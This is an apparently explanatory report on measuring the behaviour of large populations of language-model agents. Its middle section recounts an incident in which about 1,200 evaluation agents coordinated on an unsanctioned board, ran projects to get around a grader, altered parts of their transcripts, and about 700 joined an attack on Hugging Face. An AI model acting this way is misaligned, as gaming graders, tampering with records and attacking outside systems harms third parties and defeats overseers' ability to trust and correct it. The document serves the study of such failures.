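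The smallest random panels were also far off, but probably for a simpler reason. So few accounts were active that a random panel of 100 contains, on average, less than one that posted about the topic. If nobody in the panel did, heat is zero and there is nothing to divide. The reported shares of 0.8%, 9.7% and 89.5% look like simple proportions of the accounts in the ten panels, which is what an equal split would produce. Measuring a rare activity requires a larger sample, or one drawn in known proportions from active and inactive accounts.

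### From shares to interventions

When the researchers write that an agent "drove" a phenomenon, they mean only that it has a large share, which is "not a claim of counterfactual causation". Even within the formula, a share doesn't predict what removing an account would do. Setting the numbers of the most-followed 1% to zero would lower all three averages, so heat for Mythos would fall by about 11%, three times the group's share. On the real network, other accounts might post more to fill the gap, or less because they had nothing to reply to.

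The shares also depend on the baseline. Switching from a zero baseline to the first day's values gave almost unrelated rankings of 10,000 accounts (a rank correlation of 0.08 to 0.10), although the top ten changed little. A zero baseline divides the whole level of activity, while a first-day baseline divides the change since that day, which is closer to what someone investigating a sudden rise would want to know.

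The paper tests its rankings in three simulations with agents based on language models. In an economy of ten agents, replacing the actions of the five highest-ranked agents with neutral ones lowered a risk measure by 75.7%, compared with 40.0% for five random agents. In a social network of 20 agents, the reductions were 32.3% and 21.2%. Leave-one-out rankings did about as well in both. The replacement applied only to the time step being measured, so these results leave out any later response. The third simulation had 1,000 agents, but most of the simulation followed fixed rules after a language model wrote a small set of personas and messages.

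Tang and colleagues checked their scores similarly, by deleting the highest-scoring actions and continuing the simulation. In the financial market, deleting the top ten lowered the risk by 51% to 78%, depending on the language model, while deleting ten random actions lowered it by at most 8%. In the economy with Qwen-Plus, deleting the top three raised the risk by 32%. These tests go further than checking axioms because the scores could have failed them, but they use the same replayed actions as the scores. A stronger test would let the remaining agents choose their actions again.

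Such a test also has to specify the intervention, because one kind of change to an agent can affect the outcome while another does not. In the agent teams studied by Lu and colleagues, removing the orchestrator always reduced success, with Shapley values of −0.16 to −0.34, but giving it a different language model had little effect (−0.04 to +0.03). When the researchers used the measured effect of better instructions to choose which agent's instructions to improve, the success rate was 48% to 49%, compared with 44.2% when they used the effect of removal.

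To link shares in a large population to real effects, researchers would first have to choose a change somebody could make, such as limiting how far a group's messages travel. They would then predict its effect from the shares, make the change in randomly chosen runs, and let all agents react. Changing whole groups would keep the number of runs manageable. A single live network has only one population, and its members influence one another, so researchers would need either separate communities that rarely interact or changes they could switch on and off over time.

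If the predictions held for groups with large and small shares, the formula could replace reruns in that setting while using little compute. Nobody has reported such a test with a million language-model agents.

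## What could investigators trace after 1,200 agents acted together?

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills that OpenAI was running on its own models. Two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then tried to reconstruct what had happened. Tracing a failure to a single step is unreliable even in teams of a few agents, and this population was hundreds of times larger.

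### More than anyone could read

The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them.

They therefore left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 worth of model time. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was again more than three people could absorb. METR reports that the researchers had no time to read much of the output of two searches, one on large joint projects and one on how the agents organised their teams.

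The analysis agents also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The researchers checked what they could by hand but expect that errors remain. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so its analysis was not fully independent.

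METR found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, which limits any account based on them. OpenAI, however, states in its technical report that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see.

### What counts as a message?

The raw record of the agents' main message board has 1.2 million entries, but most are fragments of files. For 7 to 13 July, recognised file fragments make up 87% of the entries. These fragments reassemble into 5,161 files, about 7% of all the messages and files the researchers could categorise. The table shows the messages that were not files.

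| Type of message | Number, 7–13 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The rows add up to 70,288. METR's figure of about 63,000 non-file messages matches the sum of the first three. The researchers also built a dataset of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts instead of the board. They think this is an overcount, mainly because it includes messages that agents wrote but failed to post.

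The share for coordination is probably too low, because the program that sorted the messages counted one as coordination only if it began with a label such as "plan" or "hold". One assignment that METR quotes begins with the label for a reply, so the program would have counted it under information and ideas.

Questions and requests were very common on the board on the first evening, and information-sharing dominated later. Messages per hour peaked on 11 July, and by that afternoon about 60% of messages and files concerned the attack. A language model also rated how much each message changed what its reader did. About 90% of the messages it rated very important concerned the attack. These ratings describe the reader's visible reaction and do not measure a causal effect.

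The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The estimates are accurate enough for hourly counts, but they can't always show which of two agents acted first, especially during long stretches when no agent saw a clock.

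### How much of the record was missing?

For their first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. To check how much these covered, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had sent them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of these to a transcript in the set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

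The 285 transcripts were chosen for their connection to the attack, but they contained less than a third of the messages about it. Discovering this required comparing them with a separate record of the messages.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The researchers drew another 100 random messages, this time on any subject. They traced 93 messages to the exact actions that wrote them and six only to a likely sender, and found no sender for one. METR concludes from this that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it because many have gaps or end early.

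Finding 99 of 100 senders gives a 95% confidence interval of 94.6% to almost 100%, so "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. For the 93 exact matches, the interval is 86% to 97%. Both figures are percentages of messages rather than agents. An agent that sent 500 messages is 500 times as likely to turn up in such a sample as one that sent a single message, so some agents that sent few messages could be missing with little effect on the result.

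### How far did one coordinator's assignments reach?

One agent took charge of much of the work and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that these were about 10% of all assignments on the board while this coordinator was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others, so counting only the coordinator's own messages understates its reach. The researchers therefore followed the chains of assignments in 30 randomly chosen trajectories. Nine of the 30 agents had at some point received an assignment that originated with the coordinator.

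That is 30%, but a share based on 30 cases is very imprecise. Its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.3 × 0.7/30) ≈ 0.084

or 8.4 percentage points. An exact 95% confidence interval, which suits small samples better than doubling the standard error, runs from 15% to 49%. In a population of 1,200, that means anywhere from about 180 to 590 agents. The sample supports the claim that the coordinator's assignments reached hundreds of agents, but it can't show whether they reached a sixth of the population or half of it. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 255 trajectories.

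A larger sample wouldn't remove the other uncertainties. The analysis agents may have missed links in the chains, which would make the true share higher. An agent may also have ignored an assignment it received, or may have been about to do the same work unprompted.

At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, probably because some outside process ended them. By early that morning, all eleven agents that a model had rated as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone, and activity fell sharply. Nobody can tell from the record how much of the decline came from losing the coordinators, because many ordinary agents disappeared at the same time and the attack had found little of what the agents were looking for.

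### Duplicate work and a shared mistake

The main coordinator's reasoning mentions "too many duplicate efforts". METR counts messages but not distinct results, so it gives no estimate of how much work the agents duplicated. There are other signs of redundancy, though. Two agents appear to have independently invented the same way of organising the board about five hours apart, and a dozen or more seem to have offered contributions to a single agent's experiment.

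The agents developed rules for claiming work and for asking others to wait, with mixed results. When one agent stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, received no objection and took over its job. The absent agent later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent proposed a risky step and went ahead after giving the others about 40 seconds to object.

About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, which made shared errors likely. The most consequential was their belief that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer found in an unintended way. OpenAI had not implemented such a check. METR estimates that projects to get around the grader made up a majority of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack began.

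The belief came from a published paper about the test, and agents repeated it to newcomers. It's impossible to tell how much it spread through messages and how much agents reached it separately, since they were nearly all the same model and could read the same paper. The researchers also couldn't have found the mistake from the agents' transcripts alone, however many they read, because they needed to know how OpenAI graded the test.

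METR leaves open how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to defeat the grading. But some of their experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them, so only other agents could learn from the results. The researchers think the group reached several intermediate goals that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have, even in a long run, but they didn't test this. A test would need new runs with and without messages, and OpenAI had already deactivated the main model and locked it away.

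### What took counting, and what took reading?

Investigators could establish the group's size only by counting the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", which could mean one agent or hundreds. OpenAI's technical report gives no total in its text either. The figures of 1,200 and 700 come from METR, which had a model examine every transcript for signs of participation.

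OpenAI instead counted the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which revealed a pattern that no single transcript could show. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed. If both figures refer to distinct tasks, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board, so agents with unsolvable tasks may have joined simply because they kept going for longer. The transcripts suggest a more direct link, because they show agents concluding that their task was impossible and then looking for help. The unsolved tasks also aren't quite the same as the impossible ones. METR cites an estimate by the test's developers that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method, but models may have solved some of those in another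 way.

The researchers could establish what particular agents did by reading their transcripts closely. One transcript shows that an agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. To learn how unusual that was, the researchers had to count how many agents took part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The share of all 1,200 agents was much lower, at 58% (700 agents), because that total includes agents that weren't on the board at that point.

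Counting words can also mislead without close reading. The researchers kept seeing "PHASEONE" in messages and first took it for a stage of a joint project. They learned from the fuller set of transcripts that it was a name, usually the main coordinator's. Counting the word would have measured one agent's prominence but appeared to show a project's progress.

Investigators needed both methods to study the agents' motives, and the two reports reach different conclusions. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Its analysis agents labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. They found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. At least 86 must have been interested in both, so the two accounts are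 closer than they seem. The analysis agents labelled the grader as the main interest for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers didn't check these labels in detail and consider the two motives hard to separate.

Finding rare behaviour also requires both searching every transcript and checking the results. The researchers had all 1,300 transcripts searched for agents that considered alerting a human. The search returned ten cases, of which only three to six proved real on inspection, and none of those agents contacted anyone. If six transcripts contain a real case, a random sample of 30 would have only a 13% chance of including at least one.

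## Why can a population do what no single transcript shows?

Imagine two populations of 100 agents, in which every agent answers the same yes/no question once per run. Over many runs, each agent says yes half the time. In each run, the agents in the first population choose independently, while those in the second all copy the result of a single coin toss.

An evaluator who follows one agent through many runs can't tell which population it belongs to, because its answers look like coin tosses either way. But the share of agents that say yes varies very differently. With independent choices, its standard deviation is

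√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points, and about 96% of runs end with 40 to 60 yeses. When all the agents copy one draw, the share is always 0% or 100%, and the standard deviation is 50 points. The effective number of agents is 100 in the first population and 1 in the second.

Suppose saying yes means sending a request to a server that fails when it gets more than 60 requests. The server would fail in about 2% of the first population's runs and in half of the second's.

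### The same choices, grouped differently

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, ran an experiment similar to this example with real language models. Nine agents each had one job left and one last chance to send it to a server. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two, so a group could complete at most eight. The agents couldn't see one another's choices.

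Each prompt also contained an unexplained number. In one condition, all nine agents in a group got the same number, and in the other they got nine different ones. Across 24 groups, both conditions used the same 216 prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

| Model | Numbers within a group | Choices of server A, out of 216 | Jobs completed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Same | 160 | 5.12 |
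| GPT-6.1 Sol | Different | 158 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Same | 142 | 5.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Different | 144 | 7.25 |

In a related test, GPT-6.1 Sol agents never chose server B when their number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. Agents with the same number therefore tended to crowd onto the same server. In 17 of the 24 groups, all nine agents chose A and completed six jobs. In the other seven, most chose B and the group completed two to four. Agents with different numbers spread out across the servers.

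Someone who had all 216 transcripts from each condition, but didn't know which agents belonged together, would have had almost no way to tell which condition worked better. The effect requires a model whose choices depend on the number. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time, so the grouping made no difference for this model.

### How a group settles on a word its members don't prefer

These agents chose only once. When agents react to one another repeatedly, a group can also develop a preference that its members didn't start with, as Flint and colleagues found with their naming game. Each population consisted of copies of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B, and its agents chose between two words, such as "man" and "woman". They earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. According to Quadir's summary of the study for City St George's, University of London, populations ranged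 from two agents to a million, and the agents knew nothing about the wider population.

The researchers compared the word an agent chose first, with an empty memory, to the word its population eventually settled on. In populations of 24 Llama or GPT-4o agents, interaction strengthened an initial preference for "Mexican" over "American" and created a preference for "African" over "White" that single agents didn't have. It also tended to reverse single agents' preference for "straight" over "gay". The direction depended on the model. Agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi populations settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

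The effect of size was far from linear. This is how often GPT-4o populations settled on "African":

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

The outcome became certain at population sizes from two to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. Llama's reversal towards "gay" appeared only with six or more agents, so smaller tests would have missed it.

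In a small population, a few lucky matches can fill most agents' memories with one word and settle the matter. In a large one, no lucky streak reaches more than a small fraction of the agents, so the outcome depends on how agents typically react to mixed experiences. Flint and colleagues describe this with a mean-field theory, which ignores who met whom and tracks only what fraction of the population is in each state:

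dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the fraction of agents with memory k. The first term counts agents that leave this state after a new encounter, and the second counts those that enter it. Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The equation describes an infinitely large population, in which chance events average out, so the same starting point always leads to the same result.

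Above the critical size, the simulations matched this prediction. An agreement is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For most word pairs, either only agreement on the favoured word is stable, or agreement on either word is stable but the usual starting point leads to the favoured one. The exceptions were large Llama populations, which often failed to agree on "less" or "more". The theory accounts for this too, because neither agreement is stable for that pair.

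The study's test of individual preference covers only agents with an empty memory. With two words and up to five remembered encounters, an agent can have 1,365 memories, and the reversals come from how agents react to the non-empty ones. The researchers also measured these reactions one agent at a time for their simulations, so the study doesn't show that group behaviour is unpredictable from single agents.

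Baumann and Starnini (2026) make a similar point in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, which studies networks of 1,000 agents that decide whether to share a political post. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time, but when 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the rate was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Predictions based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared the post got the spread wrong, while mean-field predictions that also used the number of contacts closely matched the full simulations. But these agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, whereas nobody can measure a coding agent's reaction to every situation it might meet.

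Larger populations aren't always more predictable. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend songs from a list of 48, based on titles and lyrics. When agents chose independently, two random groups of 720 agents gave each song almost the same share of recommendations. When agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song, the shares differed much more between parallel runs of the same size. With nearly all of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity among independent agents did.

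One likely reason for the contrast with the naming game is that the running counts preserve early choices, while agents in the naming game remember only their last five encounters. In a single run, the winning song looks like the population's favourite, and the role of luck shows only when somebody repeats the run and another song wins.

### Better predictions of agents, worse predictions of the group

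Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested whether using transcripts to predict each agent better also improves forecasts of the group. The data were 9,455 recorded runs in which 32 agents, linked by positive and negative relationships, repeatedly agreed or disagreed with a statement. Itkin fitted small statistical models to predict each agent's next opinion, then used them to simulate the whole group, feeding each round's predictions into the next.

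Adding the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved predictions of single updates in all 16 combinations of language model, question type and test setting, and improved forecasts of the group's average opinion in 14. Adding past opinions improved predictions of single updates in 15 combinations, but made no detectable difference to the group forecasts overall.

The two kinds of accuracy moved in opposite directions for Llama on subjective questions, with new questions and new networks. The table shows the errors. The average opinion runs from −1 to +1.

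| What the statistical model knows about other agents | Error for single agents (log loss) | Error in the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The group's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| The average and the neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

Itkin chose this case as an illustration after seeing the results, so it isn't typical. New runs with 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents showed no consistent trend with population size. These runs lasted only three rounds, and in some the agents' answers hardly varied, which left little for the statistical models to learn.

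A later test on 24 new statements didn't confirm earlier signs that knowing past opinions improved forecasts for the language model Qwen and worsened them for Gemma when forecasting from the starting opinions. Past opinions did improve forecasts for Qwen that started after three observed rounds. Even then, a much simpler model that ignored the network did better than a network model fitted to the same three rounds.

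Part of the reason for the mismatch is mathematical. For a forecast that treats the agents' next opinions as independent, the total error splits into two parts:

D(P ‖ Q₁ × … × Q_N) = TC(P) + Σᵢ D(Pᵢ ‖ Qᵢ)

P is the true joint distribution of all the agents' next opinions, given what has happened so far. Pᵢ is the true distribution of agent i's next opinion, and Qᵢ is the forecast for that agent. D, the relative entropy, measures how far a forecast is from the true distribution. TC, the total correlation, measures how strongly the agents' opinions depend on one another.

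In the opening example, a forecast that gives every agent an independent 50% chance of saying yes has no per-agent error in either population. The total correlation is zero for the independent agents. For the copying agents it is 99 bits, because 100 separate coin tosses contain 100 bits of information and their single shared toss contains one. The forecast's entire error for the copying agents is in the dependence term, which no test of individual agents can measure.

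Better individual predictions reduce the second part and therefore the total. The total in turn limits how wrong the forecast of any group quantity O can be:

|true average of O − forecast average of O| ≤ range of O × √(D/2)

with D in nats and added up over all rounds. This is only an upper limit. Suppose 100 independent agents each have a 50% chance of saying yes, and a forecast gives half of them 60% and the other half 40%. All the individual forecasts are wrong, but the errors cancel and the expected yes-share is correct. Correcting the forecast for the second half cuts the total error in half and tightens the limit, yet the expected share is now 55%, which is wrong.

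Itkin didn't measure the dependence term in the recorded runs, so its contribution to the poor forecasts is unknown. Feedback is another possible cause, because each wrong prediction becomes an input to the next round.

A population of agents can also reproduce human group behaviour when its individual agents do not behave like people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) reproduced the early decline and later stabilisation of cooperation in a human experiment, although the agents varied less than people and followed different rules.

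### When information stops reaching the agents

Interaction in a larger population can also become too weak to matter. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, write the effect of a social mechanism, such as gossip or punishment, as

E(N) = Σⱼ qⱼ(N) × Δⱼ(N) + interactions

For each route j by which information can reach an agent, q is the share of decisions that information reaches by that route, and Δ is how much it changes a decision when it does. Transcripts of single agents can show Δ, but q depends on the whole population.

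In Wu and Xiao's simulation with rule-based agents, the victim of a selfish act told four randomly chosen others. As the population grew from 10 to 1,000, the share of decisions informed by relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%, and gossip's effect on behaviour almost disappeared, even though the agents' reaction to it never changed. With a public record instead of gossip, the share stayed near 93%.

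Gossip failed at a population size proportional to the number of recipients multiplied by how long a report lasted. This result comes from a revised test. In the first version, agents could remember only twenty reports, and the relationship was much weaker than predicted.

Wu and Xiao then used language-model agents, with one agent scripted to behave selfishly. In a group of eight, the agents punished selfish behaviour ten times. In a group of 64, the reporting mechanism affected none of 945 decisions. An agent in the larger group that was generous to the selfish agent did nothing odd, because it had heard nothing bad about that agent. Finding the fault required counting how many decisions the reports reached.

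When a report gave only the number of complaints, the stated population size had no detectable effect on the agents' decisions, but it did have an effect when the report also gave the percentage. The method is better at predicting the general pattern than the exact threshold. It underestimated the critical size for one published model by a factor of two to two and a half, and one of its predictions for a second family of language models failed completely.

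### Work that falls between agents

When agents share a task, each can do its own part properly and the team can still leave something important undone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model. Both had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both requirements.

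The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Claude Mythos Preview than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The teams' programs saved money in return, so "less safe" here means a different trade-off between safety and cost from the one a single agent chooses. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A model's gap on one task therefore poorly predicted its gap on the other.

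Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. A language model read every transcript and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference by 84%, to 3.9 points.

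The link may be weaker than this suggests. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's final score, and most of the reduction came from whether anyone had attempted a fix. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Still, an intervention on the sepsis task supports the link. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, restored much of the testing and fixing. Combining this with a written safety specification brought the teams back to the single agents' range. Group chats and code reviews didn't do so reliably.

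Responsibility is even less clear when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator that served all users with teams in which each user had their own agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings. The teams generally did worse in each setting. When researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value and the coordinator achieved 64%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

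Part of the problem was that many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents started or changed at least one job, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen, although the larger teams also had different scenarios. An agent that waits for the others leaves a short, harmless-looking transcript, and waiting becomes a problem only when nearly every agent does it.

In another setting, personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, and one user had a special request. The user's agent sent the request to the agent that completed the order 94% to 99% of the time, but the request was in that second agent's context at checkout only 47% to 67% of the time. The first agent's transcript shows that it sent the message, and the second's shows that it ordered using the information it had, so the failure becomes clear only when somebody compares the timing of the two. Blocking checkout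 until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for retrying alone.

Some group failures are visible in a single transcript. In a clinic with a full calendar, agents had to find room for urgent patients. When Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time and the relevant facts had arrived in several calls, the acting agent had all of those facts in 57% of cases, so a reader could find the mistake in one transcript. Opus 5 teams in the clinic also did better when their agents couldn't message one another (81.0% compared with 69.5%), so more communication doesn't always help.

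### Doesn't a complete record contain everything?

These cases support evaluating populations as a whole. Whether a server overloads or somebody tests a program depends on what the agents do together. When agents depend on one another, knowing how each behaves separately isn't enough to determine this, so someone who reads one transcript at a time can miss how their actions combine.

One objection, which is true in principle, is that a complete joint record of every agent's inputs, messages and actions already contains all the information in a population-level measure, because the measure is calculated from it. If the record shows that 100 agents read the same coin toss before answering, a single run is enough to explain why they agree. Srinivasan and colleagues also found their evidence of diffused responsibility in transcripts.

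But they found it by asking whether *any* agent in a run had tested the program. The result of the server experiment depended on which agents shared a number, and the result of the group orders depended on whether one agent read a message before it acted. These are relations among records, and somebody who checks them systematically is no longer reading transcripts one at a time but is in effect calculating a population-level measure.

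Other properties aren't in the record of any single run, however complete. If 100 agents all say yes, they might do so every time, or something they share might have led them all to say yes this time. Only further runs can show how much the result varies.

Weak dependence between agents is hard to detect by comparing a few transcripts. Suppose each of the 100 agents still says yes half the time, but any two have a correlation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the yes-share rises from 5 to 16.5 percentage points, enough to overload the server regularly, but any two agents agree only 55% of the time instead of 50%. An evaluator who compared the same two transcripts in every run would need more than 600 runs for an 80% chance of detecting this, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. An evaluator who used the yes-share of all 100 agents would need only about three runs, because each run contains 4,950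 pairs.

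## Which population-level measures are useful, and what do they hide?

The share of yes answers among 100 agents reduces their records to one number, and very different populations can produce the same number. An evaluator therefore needs to know what a measure is useful for and which differences it hides.

### Choosing a measure

In the table, N is the number of agents in a run, p_v is the share of agents that give answer v, and xᵢ is how much agent i contributes, for example in messages sent. The function abs takes the absolute value.

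| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a run succeed or do harm? | Successful or harmful runs / all runs | No information on causes or severity |
| Does the system succeed every time? | C(c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that k runs drawn from n all succeed when c of the n did | No distinction between a harmless failure and a disaster |
| Do the agents agree? | Largest p_v, or entropy −Σ p_v log₂ p_v | Same value for shared truths and shared errors |
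| Do repeated runs end alike? | Average of abs(p_v in one run − p_v in another) over all pairs of runs and all answers | Low if every run makes the same mistake |
| Do a few agents dominate? | Gini coefficient, Σᵢ Σⱼ abs(xᵢ − xⱼ) / (2N² × average x) | No information on whether the dominant agents are competent |
| How far does a message or error spread? | Agents that adopt it / N, and the time until this reaches one half | Requires a claim that evaluators can recognise after rewording |
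| How far are the answers from a target? | Total variation distance, ½ Σ abs(p_v − q_v), where q_v is the target share | Matching totals can hide individuals who behave wrongly |
| What does a success cost? | Total cost / number of successes | Harm doesn't count unless somebody prices it |

A rate depends on what the evaluator counts. A team that succeeds in 90% of runs succeeds five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), which matters to anyone who relies on it daily. If each of 100 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of an unsafe action in a run, 9.5% of runs contain at least one unsafe action. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* therefore includes a cumulative rate of unsafe actions for multi-agent systems. On Moltbook, the share of posts that received a comment was 28% or 61% in the same data, depending on whether token commands counted as posts.

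Two reasonable measures can also move in opposite directions. In their song experiment, Hashemi and colleagues measured how far recommendations moved from those of independent agents and how much parallel runs differed from each other. They then listed the most recommended songs first, instead of showing the counts in random order. With Gemini 3 Flash, this change moved populations further from the independent choices but made runs more alike. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs differed more, but the average distance from the independent choices didn't grow.

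The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when one agent does nearly everything. It can also measure how unevenly an agent spreads probability across possible answers. In an example from *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), an agent that gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a coefficient of 0.267, and one that gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a coefficient of 0.400. These values would be the same whichever option had the highest probability.

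*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) reports that the coefficient for reasoning effort rose from 0.20 in groups of 8 agents to 0.39 in groups of 512, while the share of the most active tenth of agents rose from 17% to 29%. Its "Top-1" column gives 4% for groups of 8, which can't be the most active agent's share, because the most active of 8 agents must account for at least 12.5%. The paper's "effective number of agents" measures how evenly agents share the work, not how independent their answers are.

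*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that concentration improved accuracy when the central agents were the reliable ones, but false claims from central agents also reached more of the network.

Measuring spread requires a specific item to track. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracks one false claim through a team and estimates the probability that an agent relies on the claim after reading a message that contains it. Bisconti and colleagues propose two indicators of collective risk, the time until an error reaches half the agents and the share of agents that adopts a risky behaviour, but they have not tested either.

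### Runs, not agents, are the unit to repeat

Agents in the same run aren't independent observations, and treating them as independent is an error statisticians call pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a simulated computer network, in which a million data packets from one run are one experimental unit observed a million times. It recommends summarising each run by one number, then calculating averages and confidence intervals from those numbers.

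Suppose an evaluator has ten runs of 100 agents, with a correlation of 0.3 between agents in the same run. By the formula for the effective number, each run is worth 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3 independent agents, so all ten are worth about 33, not 1,000. If half the agents say yes, the standard error of that share is 8.8 percentage points instead of 1.6. Larger runs barely help if the correlation stays the same:

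| Design | Agents in total | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs of 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 10 runs of 1,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
| 100 runs of 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 100 runs of 100 | 10,000 | 326 |

An evaluator studying populations of 100 agents has to repeat runs at that size rather than substitute many smaller ones, because ten agents may behave differently from a hundred, as they did in the naming game.

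*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether interaction changes agents that start as copies. Groups of eight spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget, and each agent answered an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after. In one scenario, the answers shifted by a total of 1.68 points across five traits, compared with 0.76 for agents that had the same instructions but no discussion.

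The title attributes this shift to social interaction, but in a further control, agents that wrote just as much alone shifted by 1.45 points, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant in either scenario. Most of the shift could therefore come from having a long history. A shift in the average also doesn't show that agents depend on one another, since they could all drift in the same direction separately.

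The correlation within runs, which is the direct evidence of dependence, ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 across four conditions. At 0.13, eight agents are equivalent to 4.2 independent ones, but 1,000 agents would be equivalent to fewer than eight. The recommendation to treat each population as one observation is therefore sensible even though the measured dependence was weak.

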